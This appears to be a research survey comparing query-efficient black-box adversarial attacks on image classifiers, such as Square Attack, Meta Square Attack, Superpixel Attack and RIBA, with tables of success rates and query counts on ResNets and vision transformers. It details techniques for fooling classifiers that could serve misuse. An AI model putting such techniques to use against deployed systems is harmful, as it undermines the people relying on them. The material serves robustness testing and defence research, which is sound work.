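RayS, a label-only attack, assigns a plus or minus sign to each pixel value, as SignHunter does. It scores a sign pattern by the smallest strength at which the pattern changes the label, and finds that strength by binary search. It starts with all plus signs, which brightens the whole image, and then flips the signs in smaller and smaller parts of the pattern.

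In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large different starting patterns had to be to change a ResNet-50's prediction. They compared common starting patterns with three structured ones of their own: alternating runs of plus and minus signs, random coloured squares, and a pattern based on the image's own frequencies. They made the last one without querying the model. They divided the image into small blocks, applied the cosine transform to each, and measured how much each frequency varied between blocks. They then drew random waves with the same variation and kept only the signs of the result.

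| Start | Mean infinity norm | Mean two norm |
|---|---|---|
| All plus signs (RayS) | 0.518 | 147.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 49.7 |
| Image from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| Alternating runs | 0.108 | 39.3 |
| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 35.1 |
| Image's own frequencies | 0.078 | 28.9 |

Brightening the whole image was by far the weakest start. The structured patterns did best under both norms, but the infinity norm exaggerates their advantage over noise. The best structured start was 79% smaller than Gaussian noise under the infinity norm and 41% smaller under the two norm. Gaussian noise has a few very large values that determine its infinity norm, while the values in a sign pattern all have the same magnitude.

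The argument for using the image's own frequencies is only partly convincing. Liu and colleagues argue that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. For changes in brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 showed strong correlations only for changes in colour, to which the networks were much less sensitive.

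A start close to the decision boundary does not guarantee a better attack, because the search must also be able to improve that start. Liu and colleagues tested each start with two searches. One divides the list of pixel values into fixed halves, quarters and so on, as RayS does. The other treats each run of equal signs in the start as a unit that it can flip. The table gives success rates within 500 queries on 200 images.

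| Start | Transformer, fixed parts | Transformer, runs | Robust network, fixed parts | Robust network, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plus signs | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Coloured squares | 75.5% | 81.5% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Image's own frequencies | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

When the attack flipped fixed parts of the pattern, starting with all plus signs worked as well as either structured start on the transformer and clearly better on the adversarially trained network. Flipping a fixed part of a structured pattern reverses its good and bad areas together, so their effects partly cancel. Flipping whole runs avoids much of this, and the structured starts then did better than all plus signs on the transformer. On the adversarially trained network, they led by only two or three percentage points, too little to be reliable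 with 200 images.

Under the infinity norm, this problem affects Square Attack less because its squares overwrite the old pattern instead of flipping it. This may be why the attack can start from a pattern as irregular as one-pixel stripes and still work well with large squares.

### Targeted attacks without scores

When the attacker sees only labels, the starting image matters much more in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. An image with random stripes may get a wrong label, but it is unlikely to get one particular label out of 1,000. Until an image gets the target label, the attacker cannot tell how close it is to succeeding. With class scores, the attacker can watch the target's score rise, so the score-based version of Square Attack can search for a target class without starting from an example of it.

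Label-only attacks such as the boundary attack usually start from a real image of the target class. This image already has the target label, but it is far from the original image, and reducing that distance takes many queries.

Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, reduced this distance by copying only a small part of the target image. They looked for starts that are close to the original and that differ from it in few pixels, because the search can then ignore the rest of the image. Their method has four steps:

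1. Take several images of the target class and use a second network to find the pixels that matter most for the label, such as an animal's face.
2. Smooth and enlarge these areas to form connected patches.
3. Scale and move the patches at random and blend them into the original image, to make 50 candidates.
4. Submit the candidates in order of their distance to the original, and keep the first that gets the target label.

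The search usually found a starting pattern among the first ten candidates. Diehl and colleagues then ran the boundary attack with low-frequency noise on Inception v3, and counted it as successful once the L2 norm of the perturbation fell below 25.89. The query counts include the search for a starting pattern.

| Start | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries | Median queries |
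|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 9% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Copied patch | 38% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Copied patch, retuned attack | 49% | 96% | 1,028 |

The main reported result is an 81% reduction in the median number of queries, from 5,485 to 1,028, but this reflects changes to the attack's settings as well as the starting pattern. Changing only the starting pattern reduced the median by 72%. The success rates pass 50% at about the median query counts, so these medians evidently cover all images, not just the successful attacks.

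Unlike stripes or squares, which exploit a general weakness of convolutional filters, a copied patch shows the network real features of the target class. In one case, the first candidate with a patch from a picture of a snake already met the success criterion. Diehl and colleagues themselves argue that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial. Part of the reduction in queries may therefore come from the generous limit on the perturbation's L2 norm, which is more than five times the usual limit of 5.

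Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, applied a similar idea to sign patterns. They randomly alter an image of the target class by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. They then subtract the original image from the altered one and keep only the sign of each difference. If the pattern does not lead to the target class, they try another alteration. The table shows how often this method led to the target class at any strength within 10,000 queries, compared with the all-plus start of RayS.

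| Dataset | RayS | One target image | Ten target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.6% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 41.2% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 42.0% | 75.1% |

Results depend on how varied the candidate starting patterns are, as well as where they come from. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a single sign pattern from a target image improved it only modestly, while trying many altered versions of the pattern helped much more.

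It is unclear how often one unaltered target image is enough. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues report a rate of 10.1% when they tried 200 strengths for each pattern, but 47.2% when they tried only one. The rates may differ because the first test clipped pixel values to the valid range, while the formula for the second does not include clipping.

In untargeted attacks, the advantage of a better start almost disappeared. Yuan and colleagues generated the starting signs from Gaussian noise and otherwise left the RayS search unchanged. This raised the success rate within 1,000 queries from 23.0% to 28.5% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the rate was 67.6% with either start.

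## Replacing parts of the hand design with learned or image-based choices

Square Attack relies on several hand-designed choices: the starting stripes, the shape of each change, the schedule for its size, and the probability of each colour and position. Later attacks replace some of these with choices learned by a network or based on the image. If an attack replaces only one choice, its gain over Square Attack shows how much that choice could be improved.

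### Learning the size and colour of the squares

Meta Square Attack, introduced by Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the stripes, the squares and the equal odds for every position. Two small trained networks, called controllers, choose the size and colour of each square.

The size controller has two inputs. One is the attack's progress, log₂(t/T + 1), where t is the current query and T is the query limit. It rises from 0 to 1. The other measures how often recent squares have helped:

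R_t = γR_t₋₁ + (1 − γ) · r_t/0.25.

Here r_t is 1 if the latest square improved the loss and 0 if not, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. R starts at 1 and stays near 1 if one square in four improves the loss. With γ = 0.9, for example, a failure lowers R from 1 to 0.9, and a success raises it to 1.3. The controller uses these two inputs to compute a side length between one pixel and the largest size allowed.

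The colour controller computes a score for each of the eight colours from the attack's progress and that colour's own recent success. The scores determine the odds of choosing each colour, but every colour keeps a minimum probability so that the attack never stops trying it. Each controller has two hidden layers of ten units, and together the two controllers have about 300 weights. None of the inputs describes the image or the classes, so the same controllers can run on other datasets.

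Training the controllers requires gradients. Yatsura and colleagues used a single ResNet-18, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and ran attacks of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images. They trained the controllers to make each square improve the loss as much as possible, ignoring its effect on later squares, because a gradient through the whole attack would have been too noisy. Square sizes in whole pixels have no useful gradient, so they also allowed fractional sizes during training. During an attack, the controllers need only the class scores, so the attacker can use them on networks whose weights are secret.

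They then attacked 16 other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 and compared the learned attack with two hand-made schedules. One was the original, scaled to each query limit. The other, from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and keeps them large for longer. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust accuracy was with the learned controllers than with the better hand-made schedule.

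| Query limit | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

Learning helps most when queries are scarce, partly because there is less room for improvement as queries increase. On one of the networks, the better hand schedule reduced robust accuracy to 69.5% after 500 queries and 50.8% after 5,000, while strong white-box attacks reduced it to 43.2%. The controllers were also trained only on attacks of up to 1,000 queries.

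### Size or colour?

Yatsura and colleagues tested every combination of schedule and colour choice on one network. These are the robust accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Size | Colour | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Equal odds | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| AutoAttack schedule | Equal odds | 80.0% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
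| AutoAttack schedule | Learned | 79.9% | 76.7% | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| Learned | Equal odds | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

In short attacks, nearly all of the gain comes from the learned sizes. When all colours are equally likely, the learned sizes beat the better hand schedule by 3.1 points at 500 queries and 3.0 at 1,000. They reach about the same accuracy in 500 queries as the hand schedules do in 1,000. At 5,000 queries, they have no advantage.

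Learned colours add nothing at 500 queries and between 0.3 and 0.8 points at higher query counts. The controller learns which colours work only during the attack, and with equal odds each colour gets only about 60 trials in 500 queries. At 5,000 queries, the original schedule with learned colours does as well as both controllers together.

To see what the size controller had learned, Yatsura and colleagues gave it artificial histories in which squares succeeded at a constant rate. The squares always shrank over time, as in the hand schedules, but they shrank more slowly when the success rate was high. The attack therefore keeps using large squares for as long as they help, which a fixed schedule cannot do because it uses the same sizes for easy and hard images. The simplest evolution strategy that Meunier and colleagues tested adjusts the strength of its noise by a similar rule. Such a rule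 for the square's side length would need no training and might give much of the same benefit.

The colour controller chose black and white more often than the other colours. Against one network, it chose each with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.125 if all eight colours were equally likely. Blue and yellow stayed near 0.125, which leaves an average of about 0.10 for the other four. Black and white squares push all three channels in the same direction, which is the best choice wherever the slopes for red, green and blue agree. This suggests that the slopes agree more often than they would by chance, at least in this network. But black and white made up only 36% of the squares, so most squares still gave the channels different signs. This fits the ablation of the original attack, in which separate signs for the channels reduced the number of queries.

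### Other datasets and the two norm

The controllers also worked on CIFAR-100, although their training did not include it. On two networks, they beat the better hand-designed schedule by 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries, but by less than half a point at 5,000.

The largest gains came in targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks with a budget of 0.05. ResNet-50 classified 77.3% of the test images correctly. After 1,000 queries per image, the original attack had moved 2.2% of the test set from the correct class to the target class, and the learned attack had moved 25.3%. However, in this test Yatsura and colleagues compared the learned attack only with the original schedule, which started with squares about 22 pixels wide and shrank them quickly to fit the low query limit. Larger squares alone might account for much of the gain. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, switching to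 the AutoAttack schedule gave about 70% of the improvement at the two lowest query limits.

For the two norm, they trained a separate size controller and kept the colour controller from the infinity norm. The gain over the better hand schedule grew with the number of queries on two CIFAR-10 networks, from 0.5 points at 500 queries to 1.8 at 5,000 on one, and from 1.1 to 1.7 on the other. The two-norm attack moves its budget between windows, so a well-chosen size may remain useful for longer.

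### Segments that follow the image

Meta Square Attack still changes squares, whatever is in the picture. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) replaced the squares with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

A standard algorithm, SLIC, computes the superpixels. It spreads starting points evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the point with the smallest value of

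colour distance + α · spatial distance,

then moves the points to the middle of their groups and repeats. With a small α, the segments follow the colours closely and can have ragged outlines. With α = 1,000, colour hardly matters and the segments are equal squares.

Oe and colleagues varied α to find which segments work best. For each setting, they measured how much the colours varied within a segment and how compact the segments were. Their measure of compactness is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.37 for a strip of 4 by 25 pixels. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 500 queries per image, using the same search each time. The most successful segments were compact and uniform in colour. However, their measure of colour variation gets smaller as segments get larger, even if the colours vary just as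 much, so the number of segments could affect the comparison.

The full attack uses α = 10 and works as follows:

1. Set every value of the perturbation to +ε, then flip them all to −ε.
2. Divide the image into four segments. With three colour channels, this gives 12 areas.
3. Take the areas in random order and flip the sign of each. Keep the flip unless it makes the loss worse.
4. Once every area has had its turn, divide the image into four times as many segments and return to step 3.

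If SLIC returns the requested number of segments, the stages take 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries, so an attack with 1,000 queries almost finishes the stage with 256 segments. On a 224×224 image, each of these segments covers the area of a 14×14 square on average.

The main test used 19 ImageNet networks, most of them adversarially trained, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Superpixel Attack beat the best of four other attacks, including the Parsimonious attack, Square Attack and SignHunter, by an average of 1.65 percentage points at 100 queries and 2.10 at 1,000. Its average lead over Square Attack alone was 2.6 points at 1,000 queries.

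One of the 19 was an ordinary ResNet-50. The success rates below include images that it already got wrong before the attack.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 33.9% | 72.0% |
| Square Attack | 47.6% | 84.6% |
| SignHunter | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Superpixel Attack | 47.5% | 87.3% |

These results do not isolate the effect of the superpixels. The new attack also differs from Square Attack in its starting pattern, and it changes one channel at a time, flips signs instead of painting over them, and tries every area exactly once per stage. The test that varied α is better evidence about shape because it kept the search the same.

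Superpixels may work because pixel gradients agree more often within an object than across its edge. A square that covers part of a dog and part of the lawn may need pixel changes of opposite sign in the two parts. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with superpixels would test this. If averaging a gradient within superpixels preserves more of it than averaging within square tiles of the same size, the image's outlines contain information about the gradient that is lost with square tiles.

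Oe and colleagues tested Superpixel Attack on the same adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Yatsura and colleagues used to test Meta Square Attack, and both allowed 1,000 queries and perturbations of up to 4/255. Superpixel Attack reduced robust accuracy to 38.0%, and Meta Square Attack reduced it to 41.7%. This is only weak evidence that Superpixel Attack is stronger, because the two studies used different test images and their results for the ordinary Square Attack also differ by at least two percentage points. The two ideas could be combined by having a controller also decide when to switch to smaller superpixels.

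### Keeping the squares and changing the search

Roith and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by using a different search with the same kind of patterns. Their consensus-based optimisation adds noise to a group of perturbations and pulls them towards a weighted average. For perturbations x₁ to x_N with losses f(x₁) to f(x_N), the average is:

c = Σ xₙ e^(−αf(xₙ)) / Σ e^(−αf(xₙ)).

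With α = 10, for example, a perturbation with a loss of 0.2 gets 20 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5.

The table combines their ResNet-50 results with those of the original Square Attack, which uses random search. A low-resolution pattern is a small perturbation enlarged to the size of the image. In the rows with 50 squares, the search adjusts only their sizes and positions.

| Search | Patterns | Failure rate | Mean queries |
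|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Low-resolution pattern | 0.2% | 1,044 |
| Consensus | Low-resolution pattern | 0.1% | 250 |
| NES | 50 adjustable squares | 17.2% | 2,700 |
| Consensus | 50 adjustable squares | 9.5% | 292 |
| Consensus | New random squares | 0.0% | 96 |
| Random search | New random squares | 0.0% | 73 |

Replacing NES with consensus-based optimisation cuts the mean number of queries by 76% when the patterns are low-resolution. With new random squares, the two searches differ by only 23 queries, and the simpler one is better, so a sophisticated search seems less necessary when the patterns are good.

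The 50 adjustable squares require choosing only 150 numbers, far fewer than a low-resolution pattern, yet they work much worse. One reason is that their colours are fixed. Another, for NES, is probably that it estimates slopes by making changes of about 0.001. Moving a square by 0.001 of the image's width shifts it by less than a quarter of a pixel, which usually leaves the perturbation exactly as it was, so the query provides no information. Squares are therefore useful for changing a perturbation but poorly suited to describing a whole one.

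The same happened with cosine patterns under a two-norm budget of 3. Against ResNet-50, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 33.7% of images when its noise changed all the low-frequency patterns at once, and on 77.0% when it changed one at a time, as SimBA does. NES succeeded on 91.8%, so changing one pattern at a time is not always necessary.

### Learning during the attack

RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, trains two small models for each image. The critic, a network with a single hidden layer of six units, predicts how well a perturbation will work. The actor consists of a normal distribution for each value of the perturbation. After every query, the attack updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, using the critic's predictions in place of new queries. Unlike Meta Square Attack, RIBA needs no training beforehand.

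On CIFAR-10, RIBA had a lower median query count than Square Attack as well as a lower mean. The medians were 50 for RIBA and 67 for Square Attack, on the same ResNet-18 with the same images and budget. On Inception v3, RIBA did better only on hard images.

RIBA still depends on hand-made choices. Using the logarithms of the class scores in its objective cut the mean number of queries on CIFAR-10 from 579 to 107, a larger effect than any ablation of the squares. Setting the target for the actor's randomness at −3 instead of the usual −3,072 cut the mean from 306 to 107. Random search avoids the first of these choices because it uses only the order of the losses, not their size. On Inception v3, Krone and colleagues also had to choose how coarse the perturbation should be, and repeating it to 64×64 pixels before enlarging it worked better than enlarging it directly.

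RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once. With eight per batch, it called the network 24 times on average instead of 107, but tried about 190 perturbations in total. Fewer calls help an attacker who pays per call or has to wait for each answer. Square Attack as designed needs the result of one square before it can try the next.

The choice of loss matters for Square Attack too. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) proposes choosing a target class during the attack. It argues that the usual margin loss already steers an untargeted attack towards the nearest wrong class, and reports that the search drifts with cross-entropy loss, which lacks this guidance. Square Attack's efficiency may therefore come partly from its loss and not only from its use of squares.

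### Smaller perturbations

Most of these attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget and try to use fewer queries. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2026) tested a general-purpose method that also tries to make the perturbation small. It uses no squares, waves or other image patterns. In each iteration, it makes ten copies of the current perturbation, adds different Gaussian noise to each, gives the better results exponentially more weight, and moves towards them. The noise starts strong and gradually weakens.

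Xu compared it with Square Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Both attacks had to make the network predict the class to which it had given the lowest probability on the original image. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the norms are twice as large as on the usual scale.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Mean two norm | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Power Homotopy | 100% | 4.68 | 1,247 |
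| MNIST | Square Attack | 100% | 9.76 | 887 |
| CIFAR-10 | Power Homotopy | 100% | 1.67 | 597 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 9.85 | 471 |
| ImageNet | Power Homotopy | 78% | 35.8 | 1,389 |
| ImageNet | Square Attack | 100% | 49.9 | 2,209 |

Each iteration takes at least ten queries in Power Homotopy and one in Square Attack. On ImageNet, the mean iteration counts therefore correspond to at least about 13,900 queries for Power Homotopy and about 2,200 for Square Attack. Power Homotopy's count includes every iteration up to its smallest successful perturbation, so the attack may have fooled the network earlier.

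Comparing the two methods by norm is also unfair, because Square Attack uses its whole budget by design and never tries to find a smaller perturbation. Its norms therefore mainly reflect the budget that Xu chose. On MNIST, the budget was 10 and the average norm was 9.76. The norms also hardly varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 on ImageNet compared with 6.5 for Power Homotopy. A fairer test would lower Square Attack's budget step by step until it failed and count all the queries. Without such a test, the results show that Power Homotopy can find much smaller perturbations, but not that squares require large ones.

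Xu's ablation also supports one principle behind Square Attack, which is to start with large changes and make them smaller. The method succeeded on 80% of ImageNet images with weakening noise and on 61% with constant noise. The principle therefore helped even without any image patterns, although Xu's method reduces the strength of the changes rather than their area.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* departs further from fixed budgets. It runs Square Attack and other searches in a latent space, a compressed representation that a generative model turns into an image. A square in this space need not correspond to a one-coloured square in the picture. Without guidance, the images from the square search had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.8 decibels, or a typical change of about 0.07 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. This exceeds the usual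 infinity-norm limit of 0.05, so the search's query counts are not comparable with those of the original attack.

### Which choices held up

Later work improved the fixed size schedule more clearly than any other part of the hand design. Choosing colours with equal probability weakens the attack only a little. There is promising evidence that the square outline can be improved, but it comes from tests that also changed other things. Yatsura and colleagues left the choice of positions and of non-square shapes for later work.

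The stripes are harder to judge, because no attack in this section replaced them alone. Superpixel Attack starts from a uniform perturbation and still matched Square Attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 after 100 queries. But its budget was 4/255, and stripes alone rarely fool a network at that budget. RIBA also started without stripes, and its median was about twice that of Square Attack on Inception v3 at a budget of 0.05. Krone and colleagues credit the starting pattern for Square Attack's fast successes there. The stripes therefore seem a good choice for convolutional networks when the budget is large.

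The most successful replacements still change a connected region in one direction. Meta Square Attack and consensus-based optimisation with random squares do this directly, Superpixel Attack uses irregular regions, and RIBA uses coarse patterns on ImageNet. Power Homotopy changes every pixel independently, and on ImageNet it used several times as many queries and failed on 22% of the images.

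## Do the features work on robust models and on networks without convolutions?

Stripes and squares should lose much of their effect on a network without convolutional filters if they work because of convolution. If they work because of what networks learn from photographs, changing the training should matter more than changing the architecture. Several experiments are relevant to these predictions, but most change more than one thing at a time.

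### Filters with gaps

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters leave gaps between the pixels they read. With a gap of one pixel, a 3×3 filter still has nine weights but covers a 5×5 window. At the usual budget of 0.05, the attack never failed. It averaged 86 queries on DRN-A-50 (median 12), 57 on DRN-C-42 (median 7) and 48 on DRN-D-38 (median 6), compared with 73 on the ordinary ResNet-50 (median 11).

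This result is close to what the argument for squares predicts. A square 50 pixels wide contains 2,116 windows of 5×5 pixels, only 8% fewer than the 2,304 windows of 3×3. Inside a one-coloured square, the gaps in a dilated filter make no difference to its response, because every pixel has changed by the same amount. So the attack does not need compact filters. But a dilated filter is still a convolution, with the same weights at every position, so the test cannot show what would happen in a network without convolutions.

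### Networks with misleading gradients

Some defences leave a network with gradients that don't lead to adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist close to the original image. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a network look robust to any attack that follows the gradient.

One well-known robust model is an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The white-box attack PGD performs poorly against it under the L2 norm. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack, with 10,000 queries for the black-box attacks.

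| Two-norm budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

Square Attack avoids the problem because it compares the loss at two distant points instead of estimating a slope. But SignHunter and SimBA don't use the network's gradients either, and both did worse than PGD with 100 starts. SignHunter fails under this norm because it has to spread its budget evenly. At a budget of 2.5, each pixel changes by only 0.089, far less than the 0.3 that the network was trained to withstand. Paired peaks can concentrate the same budget, which is enough to turn six pixels from black to white.

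These results are only weak evidence about convolution, because every attack in the table faced the same convolutional network. The differences between the attacks come from how they search and use the budget. A network without convolutions could also have misleading gradients, and Square Attack would probably have the same advantage against it.

Two training methods that restrict the size of a network's scores, or how much they differ between images, give similar results. On an MNIST network trained with one of them, logit squeezing, a single run of PGD left a robust accuracy of 70.6%, and PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce it to 5.0%. Square Attack reduced it to 2.6% in one run. A third defence averages the network's outputs over points around the image. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack.

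### The place of squares in robustness testing

These results explain why AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, includes Square Attack alongside white-box attacks. The white-box attacks usually find more adversarial examples when the gradients are reliable, but Square Attack may find examples they miss when the gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in AutoAttack's own tests.

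Square Attack can also come close to the best white-box results under the infinity norm. With a budget of 0.3, it reduced the robust accuracy of the MNIST network described above to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack known at the time. On a second robust MNIST network, it lowered the record from 93.33% to 92.58%.

Researchers still commonly used the attack to test new defences in 2026. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) and the work on gradient confusion by Javeri and colleagues both use it this way. On an undefended ResNet-50, Dashtbani and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% and a mean of 74 queries, almost exactly the original result.

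### Large squares on adversarially trained networks

AutoAttack uses much larger squares than the original attack. Yatsura and colleagues compared the two square-size schedules on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, allowing perturbations of up to 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
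| ResNet-18 | Original | 50.6% | 48.1% | 43.9% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 45.2% | 43.5% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 59.8% | 57.2% | 52.9% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 54.6% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 48.1% |

ResNet-18 classified 52.5% of the images correctly before the attack. After 500 queries, the original schedule had reduced its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and AutoAttack's had reduced it by 7.3. At 5,000 queries, the schedules' results were too close to tell apart, since the standard errors are about one point.

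Larger squares contain lower frequencies, so this result fits the finding that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. But the two schedules differ in more than their starting size, which is 5% of the image for the original and 80% for AutoAttack. AutoAttack also keeps to the timetable for 10,000 queries whatever the limit, so a short attack ends before the squares have become small. These are the sides on a 224-pixel image when the limit is 500 queries:

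| Query | Original schedule | AutoAttack schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 pixels | 142 pixels |
| 150 | 9 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 450 | 3 pixels | 71 pixels |

The original schedule uses squares of nine pixels for the last fifth of a short attack, which might be a poor use of queries on any network. An experiment would have to vary the squares' starting size and shrinking speed separately to show which one matters.

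The comparison also lacks an ordinary network. The closest evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested starting sizes on an ordinary ResNet-50 and found that 5% worked best. This suggests that larger squares do work better on robust networks. However, the ResNet-50 test used a budget three times as large and a limit of 10,000 queries, and either difference could have changed the best size.

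The results on CIFAR-10 make the frequency explanation less convincing. The original schedule starts with squares 18 pixels wide, about 30% of the area of a 32 by 32 image, and AutoAttack's starts with squares 29 pixels wide. On one adversarially trained network, the two schedules did equally well after 500 queries, but after 5,000 the original was 2.8 points ahead. By then its squares had shrunk to single pixels, while AutoAttack's were still four pixels wide. So fine changes helped against a robust network once the attacker had enough queries, even though Yin and colleagues had used CIFAR-10 to measure the shift towards low frequencies after adversarial training.

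With either schedule, Square Attack finds a smaller share of the possible adversarial examples on robust ImageNet networks than on ordinary ones. Strong white-box attacks reduce the robust ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.4% to 27.6%. Square Attack with AutoAttack's schedule reduced it to 48.1% after 5,000 queries, less than half of that drop. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images within 10,000 queries. Both networks use convolutions, so training must account for most of this difference.

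### What a transformer does with an image

The obvious network without convolutions to test is a vision transformer. The common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. It multiplies each patch by the same weights to produce a list of numbers, then passes the lists through attention layers, which update each list using information from all the others. An MLP-Mixer also starts from patches but replaces attention with simpler layers that mix information across positions.

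Applying the same weights to every patch is a convolution, with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16, so the transformer is an imperfect test of networks without convolutions. It does lack the long series of small, overlapping filters that follows in a convolutional network. According to Tsuzuku and Sato's Fourier analysis, a layer with this stride is most sensitive to a combination of up to 256 frequencies, so there is less reason to expect a single wave to be the worst input.

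### Squares and tiles on transformers

Javeri and colleagues give a direct comparison from 2026. They attacked two ready-made ImageNet networks with an infinity-norm budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. These are the success rates without any defence:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Bandits with tiles | 87.1% | 76.5% |

Squares also work without a convolutional network. They failed on about four times as many images with the transformer, but still on only 2.1%. The tile attack's success rate fell more, although it also had more room to fall. Success rates this close to 100% are a poor measure of efficiency, and a smaller budget would show the differences between the networks more clearly.

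Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) tested more networks with the tile attack in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They used 100 images, a two-norm budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Network | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 861 |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 743 |
| ResNet-50, extra training images | 85% | 893 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1,307 |
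| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 2,558 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 41% | 1,748 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 87% | 1,697 |

Successful attacks on ViT-B/16 took 76% more queries than those on the standard ResNet-50. But the two transformers had first been trained on a much larger set of images, and the table shows that training data can matter as much as architecture. Extra images alone lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 94% to 85%, below that of ViT-B/16. The two mixers have the same basic design, but their success rates differ by 46 points, far too large a gap to be chance even with 100 images. Benz and colleagues warn that using publicly available models makes it nearly impossible to rule out other factors.

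Their white-box tests include a more closely matched pair of models. A ViT-B/16 trained only on the standard ImageNet images was 76.7% accurate, and ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate. Under PGD with a tiny budget of 0.3/255, the transformer misclassified 68.3% of test images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. The transformer was therefore harder to attack even with access to its gradients. This general difference, rather than the shape of the pattern, probably explains some of the extra queries that tile attacks need on transformers.

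Comparing attacks on the same network avoids that problem. RIBA had a higher median query count than Square Attack on Inception v3, but Krone and colleagues found that its median was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's on ViT-B/16. They infer that the stripes are an inefficient start against transformers. That may be right, but RIBA used the intermediate 64×64 step only for Inception v3, so its own patterns also differed between the two networks. RIBA may therefore have done better on the transformer even if the stripes did no worse. Repeating the original ablation on ViT-B/16, with the same squares and four different starts, would distinguish between the two explanations.

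### Why repeated stripes might suit convolutions

Benz and colleagues also ran a toy experiment relevant to the stripes. They trained three small networks of about equal size to tell apart two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. Then they computed the perturbation that would make each network confuse the two images.

The perturbation consisted of stripes repeated across the whole image for the convolutional network and a single stripe in the centre for a fully connected network. For the transformer, it consisted of square patches, probably because the transformer cuts the image into patches. The convolutional network was also the easiest to fool. One white-box attack needed a perturbation with a two norm of 12.6 for it, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the transformer.

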